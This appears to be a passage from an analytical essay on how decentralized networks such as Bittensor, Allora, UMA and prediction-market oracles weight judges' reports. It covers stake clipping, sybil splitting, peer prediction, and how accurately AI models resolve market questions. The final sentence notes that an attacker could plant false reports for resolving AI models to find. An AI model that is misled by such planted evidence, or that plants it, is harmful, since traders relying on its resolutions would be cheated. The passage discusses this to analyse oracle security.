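4. A miner's rank is the sum, over all validators, of stake × clipped score. Miners split their 41% in proportion to rank.
5. Each validator acquires a bond with each miner, equal to the validator's share of that miner's rank. The bond moves only a tenth of the way to its new value each time, so a validator who recognises a good miner early, and whose score survives clipping, keeps a larger share for a while.
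6. A validator's pay is the sum, over all miners, of bond × the miner's share of pay.

If scores stay the same for long enough, the last two steps make a validator's pay proportional to its stake times the sum of its scores after clipping. Validators therefore earn less the more their scores exceed the median.

Suppose Ana has 60% of the stake in a subnet, Ben 30% and Chloe 10%. The subnet has two miners, one strong and one weak. Ben and Chloe score them correctly, but Ana scores the weak miner above the strong one.

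| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Score for the strong miner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Score for the weak miner | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Strong miner's score after clipping | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Weak miner's score after clipping | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Share of validators' pay | 79% | 16% | 5% |

Validators holding only 40% of the stake gave the strong miner more than 0.2, so Ben's and Chloe's scores of 0.8 are capped at 0.2. Ana's 0.8 for the weak miner is not reduced, because she holds more than half of the stake. The strong miner's rank is 0.20 and the weak miner's is 0.56, so the strong miner gets 26% of the miners' pay.

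A plain stake-weighted average would have given the strong miner 44%, and counting each validator equally would have given it 60%. Ana would need 89% of the stake to bring the stake-weighted average down to the 26% that clipping produced, so clipping gives a majority holder more influence than her stake alone would.

It also punishes the two validators who were right. If Ben had copied Ana's scores without testing anyone, he would have earned 32% of the validators' pay instead of 16%. UMA's voters face a similar choice, but a dissenter there typically loses 0.1% of their stake per vote, while Ben loses half his income. Bittensor's *Consensus-based Weights* refers to a working paper on strengthening the penalty for validators who copy others' scores, so copying is a known problem.

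Ana's wrong judgement also increases her weight. If this round of pay adds 10% to the total stake and all three validators restake it, her share rises from 60% to 61.7%. In a Kelly market, a trader with a bad forecast loses weight on average when questions settle. Yuma Consensus has no outcome to settle against, so it uses agreement with the majority of stake instead.

### What the median protects against

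Bittensor designed the procedure to stop a minority from rewarding itself. Suppose Ana has only 45% of the stake, Ben has 40% and Chloe 15%, and their scores are the same as before. Because Ben and Chloe together now hold more than half the stake, the clipping suppresses Ana's wrong judgement instead of their correct ones. The strong miner gets 73% of the miners' pay, and Ana's share of the validators' pay falls to 25%.

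The specification tests this protection in simulated subnets with 512 participants, 64 of them validators. Honest validators hold a majority of the stake and score correctly on average, while the others collude to give their own miners high scores. With 60% of the stake, the honest group keeps its share only if its miners supply at least 60% of the subnet's real value when all honest validators give identical scores, 67% when scores typically vary by a fifth of their average, and 73% when they vary by two-fifths. According to Bittensor, real scores usually vary by one-fifth to two-fifths.

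At the upper end, colluders with 40% of the stake who supply 30% of the value can eventually gain a majority of the stake. Bittensor compares this with Bitcoin's 51% attack. None of the simulations covers a majority that is honest but mistaken, as Ana was.

A subnet can soften the penalty for high scores by basing validators' bonds on their unclipped scores. Ben would then earn 22% of the validators' pay instead of 16%, though the strong miner would still get only 26%. According to the specification, full penalties also hit validators who explore promising newcomers, but they remain the default. A plainer guide, also called *Yuma Consensus* and updated in August 2026, describes the benchmark as the judgement of "the most trusted validators (as measured by stake)". This description treats stake as evidence of reliability, an assumption that needs testing.

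### What Lui and Sun found

Lui and Sun (2025) made the most detailed attempt in *Bittensor Protocol*, collecting 6.66 million daily records for 121,567 wallets across all 64 subnets then active, from March 2023 to 12 February 2025.

In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake, and they held less than half in only three subnets. Rewards were less concentrated, with the top 1% receiving a median of 24%.

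The 90% figure exaggerates how few judges there were, because most of the wallets belonged to miners, who don't need a large stake and whose stake doesn't affect scores. Lui and Sun also report a concentration index for validators alone, calculated as the sum of their squared stake shares. The median subnet's index was 0.060, equivalent to about 17 validators with equal stakes, while the most concentrated subnet's was 0.47, equivalent to about two. Larger and older subnets tended to be less concentrated.

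They then measured how stake, reward and performance moved together within each subnet. The table gives the correlations.

| | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | about 0 |
| Performance and reward | about 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

Lui and Sun conclude that Bittensor pays for stake far more than for quality. The figures support that less well than they seem to.

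Validators' rewards closely track their stake because the payment rule multiplies by stake. The link between miners' stake and reward is harder to explain, because their own stake isn't in the formula for their pay. Miners' earnings probably drive their stake, although Lui and Sun say the reverse. The network adds rewards to stake, so miners who have earned a lot will hold a lot unless they sell.

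The performance measure is a bigger problem. Lui and Sun measure miners' performance by trust, which the specification defines as a miner's stake-weighted score after clipping divided by the score before it. In the example, the strong miner's trust is 0.20/0.44, or 45%, and the weak miner's is 100%. Trust therefore measures agreement among staked validators, and here it ranks the weak miner above the strong one. The measure of validators' performance has the same flaw, because Ana holds 60% of the stake and so none of her scores can be clipped.

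Trust also doesn't measure how high the scores were. If every validator gives one miner 0.01 and another 0.20, both have perfect trust, although the second earns twenty times as much. A subnet that paid exactly according to quality could therefore show almost no correlation between trust and reward. So the correlation of 0.10 to 0.30 between them doesn't show that Bittensor pays badly for quality, and the correlation of about 0 between miners' stake and trust doesn't show whether stake follows skill. This objection doesn't affect the evidence on concentration, which doesn't depend on trust.

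One of the proposed remedies, which pays miners partly by trust, has the same flaw. Paying by trust alone necessarily raised the correlation between trust and reward, by 0.36, but it would pay the miners with scores of 0.01 and 0.20 the same.

### The proposed cap and the proposers

Lui and Sun's main security proposal is to cap the stake counted for each wallet at the 88th percentile of wallet stakes. In their data, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%, with similar results for daily, weekly and monthly records. Formulas that shrink large stakes without capping them made a majority only two to three times harder to assemble.

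A cap on counted stake can help judgement as well as security. If Ana's 60 tokens counted as 30, the same as Ben's, she would have 43% of the counted stake and the strong miner's pay would rise from 26% to 73%. But she could undo this by splitting her tokens between two wallets. Lui and Sun counted wallets, and one person can own many.

Lui and Sun both work for FLock.io, which competes with Bittensor. *FLock*, the company's description of its own system, describes a system in which training nodes submit AI models to validators, who score them and agree on a ranking, and everyone must stake to take part. The company also took part in Bittensor. *Bittensor subnet ‘FLock OFF’ now live* (2025) announced the company's own subnet, number 96, in May, a few weeks before Lui and Sun's study appeared. FXEmpire's *Verathos* now lists a different project on subnet 96. These interests are a reason to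 check how Lui and Sun interpret their results, but the data come from a public blockchain, so anyone can recalculate the figures.

### What has changed since February 2025

Lui and Sun's analysis stops at 12 February 2025 because Bittensor changed its rules the next day. Until then, the 64 largest validators voted on how to divide new TAO among the subnets. Each subnet now has its own token, which people buy by staking TAO in it, and their purchases determine its share. That share depended on the token's price until November 2025 and has since depended on how much TAO flows in (Maymin, 2026, *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*). Money therefore influences both which subnets get funding and how the miners inside them are scored.

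Maymin, who co-owns a Bittensor project, studied the token prices of 128 subnets up to March 2026. Under the formula that sets these prices, the same purchase moves a small subnet's price much more than a large one's. Staking 100 TAO raises the token's price by 21% if the subnet's pool holds 1,000 TAO, but by only 0.2% if it holds 100,000. Tokens of the smallest third of subnets outperformed those of the largest third by an average of 1.17 percentage points a day until the network halved its payments in December 2025, and by 0.51 afterwards. This suggests that the payments pushed up small subnets' prices, although the drop is only just statistically significant. A rising price is therefore weak evidence that investors have found better AI.

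According to Taostats' *Stake Weight*, a validator's weight in a subnet is now its stake in the subnet's token plus 0.18 times the TAO people have staked with it on the root network, which isn't tied to any one subnet. A validator with 1,000 subnet tokens and 10,000 TAO on root has a weight of 2,800. In *State of Bittensor*, a report from the trading firm FalconX, Gaspar found that the top 20 to 50 holders have most of the token supply in many subnets. He also noted that Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, was the second-largest validator on root in April 2026. Kraken's stake may largely reflect how many customers keep coins there, which has little to do with how well it judges AI.

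Gaspar, who also has a business interest in Bittensor, reports that on 16 April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of the tokens meant for their miners. Miners tend to sell what they earn, and since November 2025 a subnet's funding has fallen when money flows out of it. In those 67 subnets, the validators' scores had almost no effect on miners' pay, however accurate they were.

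In July 2026 Bittensor changed how validators on root compete. *Root Reborn* (2026) says that under the old rules "stake gravitates to size, and size compounds", and that validators who earn more for their backers will now attract stake. That rewards picking subnets whose tokens do well, which is a different skill from scoring miners. The accompanying guide, also called *Root Reborn*, adds that a new root validator's weight in each subnet passes to the subnet's owner unless the validator opts out. Owners already design the scoring rules and take 18% of the tokens, and the default gives them more of the judging too.

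The network has paid for substantial work. Before leaving in April 2026, the AI lab Covenant used its subnet, Templar, to train a 72-billion-parameter language model across many participants' computers. Sales to customers are a check on quality that doesn't depend on validators, and Gaspar puts them at about $17 million a year. In July, Bittensor paid miners about $414,000 a day, or $151 million a year, so sales covered about a ninth of what miners earned. New technology may still deserve a subsidy of that size, but stakers' judgement determines who receives it, and customers have confirmed only a small part of that judgement so far.

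### Allora's weights from past and predicted error

Allora, another blockchain network for AI, weights models' predictions by accuracy and combines them. *Allora* (2024), the paper that introduced it, describes a network that outperforms its individual participants by design, which is possible only if the weights are close to right.

Weights based on past accuracy adapt slowly, because it takes many rounds to tell skill from luck. A model that does well in calm markets may fail in a crash long before its average accuracy reflects the failure. Pfeffer (2025), in *How Forecasters In Allora Make AI Context-Aware and Smarter*, describes Allora's solution, in which some participants, called forecasters, predict how accurate each model will be in the current round, and the network adjusts the weights to match.

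Suppose two models have error variances of 1 and 4, as Ana and Ben did in the inflation example, so that their best weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If a crash swaps the two variances, those weights give a combined variance of 2.6, about twice that of equal weights. A forecaster who saw the change coming could reverse the weights and reduce the combined variance to 0.8.

*Context-Aware Inference via Performance Forecasting* (2025), a paper from the Allora Foundation, tested the idea in a network with a similar design and found that adding a forecaster can improve accuracy. The gains were larger when the forecaster predicted how a model would perform relative to the network's combined answer or to the other models. A plausible reason is that a volatile day makes every model worse without changing how much weight each one deserves.

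Allora's approach depends on a correct answer arriving later. Tomorrow's bitcoin price will show which model was closer, so a bad model gets a bad record even if its owner is wealthy. Much of the work on Bittensor, such as generating images or replying to questions, never gets such an answer. Even for prices, someone has to report the result to the blockchain, so Allora still needs an oracle.

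## Ways to tie weight to reliability, and the problem of fake identities

A simpler way than Allora's to limit the influence of wealth is to count large stakes for less, for instance by giving each account votes equal to the square root of its tokens. This doesn't require knowing the correct answer, but it fails on networks where accounts are free and anonymous, which is the main reason stake weighting is still used.

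### Why large stakes can't count for less

Under square-root weights, 100 tokens count as 10 votes if held in one account but as 100 votes if split evenly across 100 accounts.

Every rule of this kind has the same weakness. Suppose an account with m tokens gets f(m) votes, and f(m) is more than zero. Someone with a tokens can open accounts of m tokens each until fewer than m are left, which gives them more than

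(a/m − 1) × f(m)

votes. Since m and f(m) are fixed, this total grows in proportion to a. However little the rule gives to one large account, a large holder who splits gets votes at least in proportion to their tokens.

Fees don't change this, as Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026) prove in *Concave is the New Linear*. If opening an account and voting from it costs c tokens, an account holding m tokens costs m + c in total. Under square-root weights, the best plan is to leave c tokens in each account, which yields 1/(2√c) votes per token. With a fee of 0.01 tokens, a holder of 100 tokens can run 5,000 accounts and cast 500 votes. Quadrupling the fee halves the votes per token, but votes remain proportional to money.

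A rule that gives large stakes more than proportional weight has the opposite fault, because it rewards pooling. If votes equal the square of the tokens, two people with 10 tokens each have 200 votes in total, but 400 if they pool their tokens. Let f(n) be the votes given to n tokens. To ensure that splitting never gains votes, f(a + b) must be at least f(a) + f(b), and to ensure that pooling never does, it must be at most that. A rule that meets both conditions must make them equal, so n tokens count exactly n times as much as one. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, proved a more general version for rewards in Bitcoin-like networks, where a participant's share may depend on everyone's contributions. Among rules that treat all accounts alike and pay out the whole reward, only the proportional one gives no advantage to splitting or pooling,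 provided that people care only about their average income.

Bennett and colleagues also estimated what splitting would cost an attacker by recounting the ten latest votes in each of five DAOs under square-root weights. On average, matching all the votes cast at Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, would cost $302.6 million under one token, one vote, but only about $75,000 under square roots. The square-root figure is this low because the recount assumes that only the attacker splits. A visible attack might bring out more voters, and if everyone split, the vote would be token-weighted again, because the rule penalises only those who don't split.

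### Checking who people are

The proof does not apply if the system knows which accounts belong to the same person. For example, an exchange that checks its customers' identities can enforce a trading cap. On open networks, proof-of-personhood schemes try to issue one credential per person, using biometric scans (Worldcoin) or people's social connections (BrightID).

Bennett and colleagues list three drawbacks of requiring credentials to vote. People have to give up some privacy, those who can't or won't enrol lose their vote, and attackers can buy credentials from people who have them. Attackers who buy credentials are again paying a fee per account, but a higher one. If 2,000 verified people vote and a credential sells for $50, matching their votes costs $100,000. That may be enough to protect a dispute over $20,000, but not one over $7 million.

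Bennett and colleagues also suggest requiring two majorities, one weighted by tokens and one that limits the influence of large holders. An attacker who wins the second vote with fake accounts still has to buy enough tokens to win the first. The rule suits spending decisions, because a proposal that fails leaves things as they were. But a disputed contract has to pay somebody, so the system would need another way to decide when the two votes disagreed.

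Giving every verified person an equal vote also leaves the weights unrelated to reliability. Identity checks make better weights possible, but the weights themselves have to come from another source.

### Records and reputation

Weights based on people's records on settled questions, such as those in the Good Judgment Project's polls, don't depend on money, but someone can still exploit them with fake accounts. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. Someone with 1,024 accounts can submit a different set from each, and one account will have a perfect record. The owner can then abandon the other 1,023.

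A betting market is immune to this trick. Suppose someone puts $1 in each of 1,024 accounts, one for every possible set of answers to ten yes/no questions. If every price is 50 cents and each account bets everything on its answers, the perfect account doubles its money ten times and ends with $1,024. The others end with nothing, so the owner only breaks even. A record-based system could copy this by giving each new account a small starting weight and multiplying it after every question according to how the account did. But if accounts are free, an attacker can open enough of them for the small starting weights to add up. The system therefore has to charge for entry, which means people can again buy starting weight, although the record counts for more as questions settle.

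Some designs prevent people from transferring reputation between accounts, so that attackers can't buy influence just before a valuable vote, as they can under UMA's rules. But an account's owner can still sell its secret key, which gives the buyer control of the account and its reputation. The owner can also sell a single vote. If an account's reputation brings in $50 a month and its owner discounts future income at 1% a month, the reputation is worth about $5,000. A $6,000 bribe would then be worth taking even if the owner lost the account as a result. Reputation therefore deters dishonesty only up to the value of the future income it brings.

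### Keeping stake as a bond

A stake can make lying expensive without determining whose judgement counts most. Liu and colleagues propose a system that sets the bond separately for each disputed market. It estimates how much an attacker could gain from a false result, for instance from the money tied up in open contracts, and requires enough total stake that anyone controlling the vote would risk at least that amount. If half the stake controls the vote and the possible gain is $1 million, voters have to commit $2 million in total.

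The system offers voters a reward for checking the evidence, and goes ahead only if enough of them commit. In simulations based on past Polymarket and UMA data, 99% of the markets that went ahead needed a reward of at most about $120 under the baseline assumptions, and less than $500 when checking was expensive.

These bonds work because anyone who thinks the vote was wrong can pay to send it to a trusted reviewer. The reviewer can take the stakes of those who backed a false answer and use the money to compensate traders, a check that UMA's vote lacks. How well the bonds protect traders depends on how good the reviewer is, and traders have to trust someone who isn't anonymous.

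Liu and colleagues still weight votes by stake. If weights came from voters' records instead, each voter's bond would have to be proportional to their weight. Otherwise a few people with excellent records could swing a $1 million dispute while risking little. In the $2 million example, a voter with 10% of the weight would have to post $200,000. A reliable voter without that much money would need a backer or have to accept less weight, so wealth would still limit influence on the questions with the most money at stake.

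### Square roots with random panels

*ETH-Staked Oracle for Prediction Markets*, a proposal posted on the Ethereum Research forum in February 2026, combines several of these ideas. Participants stake at least 1 ETH and wait 14 days before they can vote. For each disputed market, the system draws two panels at random, with each person's chance of selection proportional to the square root of their stake. The panels vote secretly and at the same time. If the panels agree, the result is final after 48 hours; otherwise, a third panel breaks the tie. Panel members on the losing side lose between 2% and 15% of their stake, depending on the market's trading volume.

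The proposal accepts that attackers will split their money and estimates what this would cost them. It assumes 10,000 honest participants with stakes of 5 ETH each, and the square roots of those stakes add up to 22,360. An attacker with about 22,400 accounts of 1 ETH would then expect half the places on every panel, at a cost of $52 million when ETH is at $2,300. If selection were proportional to stake, the attacker would have to match the honest participants' total of 50,000 ETH, which would cost $115 million. So selecting by square root cuts the cost of the attack by more than half, unless honest people split their stakes too.

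Micah Zoltu, whose objections Antoine (2026) summarises in *After Governance Capture*, pointed out on the forum that a successful attacker gets the $52 million back, so it isn't a cost. Attackers can also work out their share of the places before they act, and open accounts over many months to avoid notice. The proposal's author conceded these points and wrote that "Detection is not a defense."

The proposal estimates that a failed attack on a $10 million market would cost the attacker $8 million, against a profit of $5 million if it succeeded. But that estimate assumes the attacker loses 15% of their whole stake, whereas the rules penalise only people who sat on a panel. Two panels of the maximum size have 4,000 places in total. If the attacker holds half of them with 1-ETH accounts, a failed attack costs 300 ETH, or about $700,000. The attack is then profitable on average if its chance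 of success is more than about 12%.

Zoltu found a worse problem, which was that the original rules gave most of the losers' stakes to the winners, so a successful attacker would also collect money from honest voters. His estimate of $17 million assumes that every honest participant would lose 15%, but the figure is still about $3.5 million if only the panel members are counted. The author agreed to consider sending the money to a common treasury instead.

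Random panels protect against a minority here as they do in Astraea. But an attacker with a minority of the places can still win if too few honest members turn up. With 40% of the places, the attacker wins once more than a third of the honest members stay away.

The proposal also gives each participant a quality score, which rises by one when they vote with the majority and falls by one when they don't. The score has the same flaw as Bittensor's trust measure, because it counts agreement as accuracy. The author noted that someone could build up a good score on small markets and then cheat on a large one.

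### Scoring reports against other reports

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, is designed to correct a fault in paying people for matching the majority. It scores a report by how well it predicts other people's reports, so nobody needs to know the truth.

Suppose 90% of the products on a site are good, and inspectors judge each product correctly 80% of the time. An inspector who sees a bad result would still put the chance that the next inspector reports "good" at 62%, because most products are good. An inspector paid for matching the next report would therefore report "good" despite the bad result.

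Peer prediction treats each inspector's report as a forecast of the next inspector's report. The organiser calculates that an inspector who saw a good result should put a 78% probability on the next report being "good", and that one who saw a bad result should put it at 62%. The organiser then uses a proper scoring rule to score the forecast implied by each report. An inspector who saw a bad result expects a Brier score of 0.237 for reporting it honestly and 0.265 for reporting "good" (lower is better). The honest report therefore has the better expected score, even though most other inspectors will probably report "good".

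This works only if the others are honest too. If everyone always reports "good", each gets a Brier score of 0.047, far better than the 0.19 that honest inspectors average. The organiser also has to know the 90% and the 80% in advance.

With Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, the organiser doesn't need to know these figures. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and they are rewarded if their answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. If 40% of people report "bad" but the typical prediction was 25%, each person who reported "bad" scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and each person who reported "good" scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. A second score rewards accurate predictions. The idea is that people who have seen something bad give higher estimates than everyone else of how many others have seen it, so true answers tend to be more common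 than predicted.

Fake identities break both methods. Someone who runs most of the accounts writes the reports that the system uses to score their own.

Peer prediction can also help choose whose forecasts to use, even when it isn't used to pay anyone. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, tested this on 14 sets of human forecasts, including data from the Good Judgment Project. They scored each person using only other people's forecasts, kept the top 10% (or the top ten people, if that was more) and averaged their forecasts. Across the sets, this gave average Brier scores of 0.22 to 0.23 on the scale from 0 to 2, against 0.29 for the plain mean of everyone's forecasts. Five peer-prediction scores did about equally well. On one set, the group selected this way was as accurate as one picked with knowledge of the outcomes.

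The method assumes that people's errors are independent once the truth is known. When a crowd shares a misconception, the people who agree with it look like experts. On one set of 90 questions, where the majority was right only 62% of the time, the selected forecasters scored between 0.52 and 0.54, which is worse than the plain mean (0.47) and worse than saying 50% every time (0.50). Gains tended to be smaller where each person had made fewer forecasts. The forecasters weren't competing for weight, so the test doesn't show how well the scores work when someone tries to game them.

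### Paying for resistance with accuracy

Sometimes everyone reports honestly, but someone has manipulated the thing they measure. Song, Rolandi and colleagues (2026) study this in *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction*, with the example of schemes that pay landowners for storing carbon in their soil. Most computer models that estimate soil carbon from reflected light give higher readings when the soil is dry, so a landowner can earn more by drying the site before the measurement.

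Song and colleagues could estimate the carbon and the drying together because dryness affected the eight models in the study very differently. If it had affected every model in the same way, a dry site would have looked exactly like one with more carbon, and no rule that paid more for more carbon could have discouraged drying.

In a simplified case, model A's reading rises by 1 for each unit of drying and model B's rises by 0.2. The combination 1.25 × B − 0.25 × A cancels the drying. Its weights sum to 1, but one is negative, and their squares sum to 1.625. The effective number of forecasters is the reciprocal of that sum, about 0.6, so the combination does worse than either model alone when nobody cheats.

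In Song and colleagues' experiments, the usual average, which gives more accurate models more weight, overstated carbon by 57% under the strongest manipulation, while the joint estimate was off by about 1% on average. But when nobody cheated, the typical error was 57% for the joint estimate and 24% for the usual average. Random errors partly cancel out over many sites, while overstatement from cheating does not, so a large buyer might accept the joint estimate despite its larger typical error, though someone paid for a single field might not.

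The alternative is to keep the accurate average and require a bond. A landowner who overstated the carbon in a typical field by a fifth, before the models average it, would gain $483. The test for drying flags this cheating only 7.7% of the time, and it flags honest landowners 5% of the time. The bond would therefore have to be $17,785, about 37 times the gain, to deter cheating. Honest landowners would then lose an average of about $890 a round to false alarms, a fifth of the $4,269 they earn.

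Peer scoring keeps the reporters honest unless all of them collude. If all eight add the same amount to their readings, neither the peer scores nor the drying test changes. Song and colleagues conclude that a working system would need secret reports and protection against fake identities.

### AI systems as resolvers

An AI system can check the evidence and give an answer without anyone weighting votes. Chainlink tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 1,660 settled Polymarket questions, and it got 89.3% right. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) compares this with 98.2% for the answers people propose to UMA's oracle. GPT-4o was right on 99.7% of sports questions but only about 85% of politics and cryptocurrency questions. The test included only markets with more than $100,000 of trading, which tend to get a lot of press coverage, according to Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in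 AI Oracle Development*.

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) tested whether several models do better than one. Three models from different companies read the same search results for 1,189 settled Kalshi questions. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' stated confidence was right 83.4% of the time. A simple majority would have reached about 91% if the models' errors had been independent, but when one model was wrong, each of the others was usually wrong too.

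Agreement between the models was a useful guide to which answers to trust.

| How the three models answered | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed, with high average confidence | 563 | 97.9% |
| All agreed, with lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% |
| Two against one | 211 | 57.8% |

An oracle could settle the first group automatically and send the rest to people. Automatic settlement would cover about half the questions, but probably the half that people already settle without a dispute.

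Many of the errors came from missing evidence. For a question about whether the S&P 500 would pass a certain level, the search returned only old forecasts, and all three models wrongly concluded that it hadn't. When Kota had the models debate before voting, accuracy fell to 76%. Kota blames confident models for talking others out of correct answers, but 45 answers changed from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, a net loss of only two. So the models' first answers must already have been worse than in the test without debate, perhaps because the instructions were different.

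Newer models with live web access did better on clearer questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used three copies of an agent running on Gemini 3 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the tiebreaker, to settle 1,499 questions. An expert checked 100 of them and found four errors: two wrong answers, and two questions that the system should have cancelled because the specified source had not published the data. The Gemini agents never cancelled a question on their own. Other AI agents had already removed ambiguous questions, so the remaining ones were easier to settle than disputed markets.

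On disputed markets, the best model that Wen and colleagues tested matched UMA's votes about 90% of the time. Models have improved since these tests, so the accuracy figures are probably out of date. The errors that models share may persist, because different models still rely on the same web pages. A hundred anonymous accounts that run the same model add little to what one account would report. An attacker could also run a hundred accounts that ignore the model and report whatever pays. A platform can avoid fake accounts by running the model itself, but then traders have to trust the platform's choice of model, instructions and sources.

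None of these tests included anyone trying to mislead the models. Someone with a large bet could publish false reports for the models to find, which may cost much less than buying 14 million UMA tokens.
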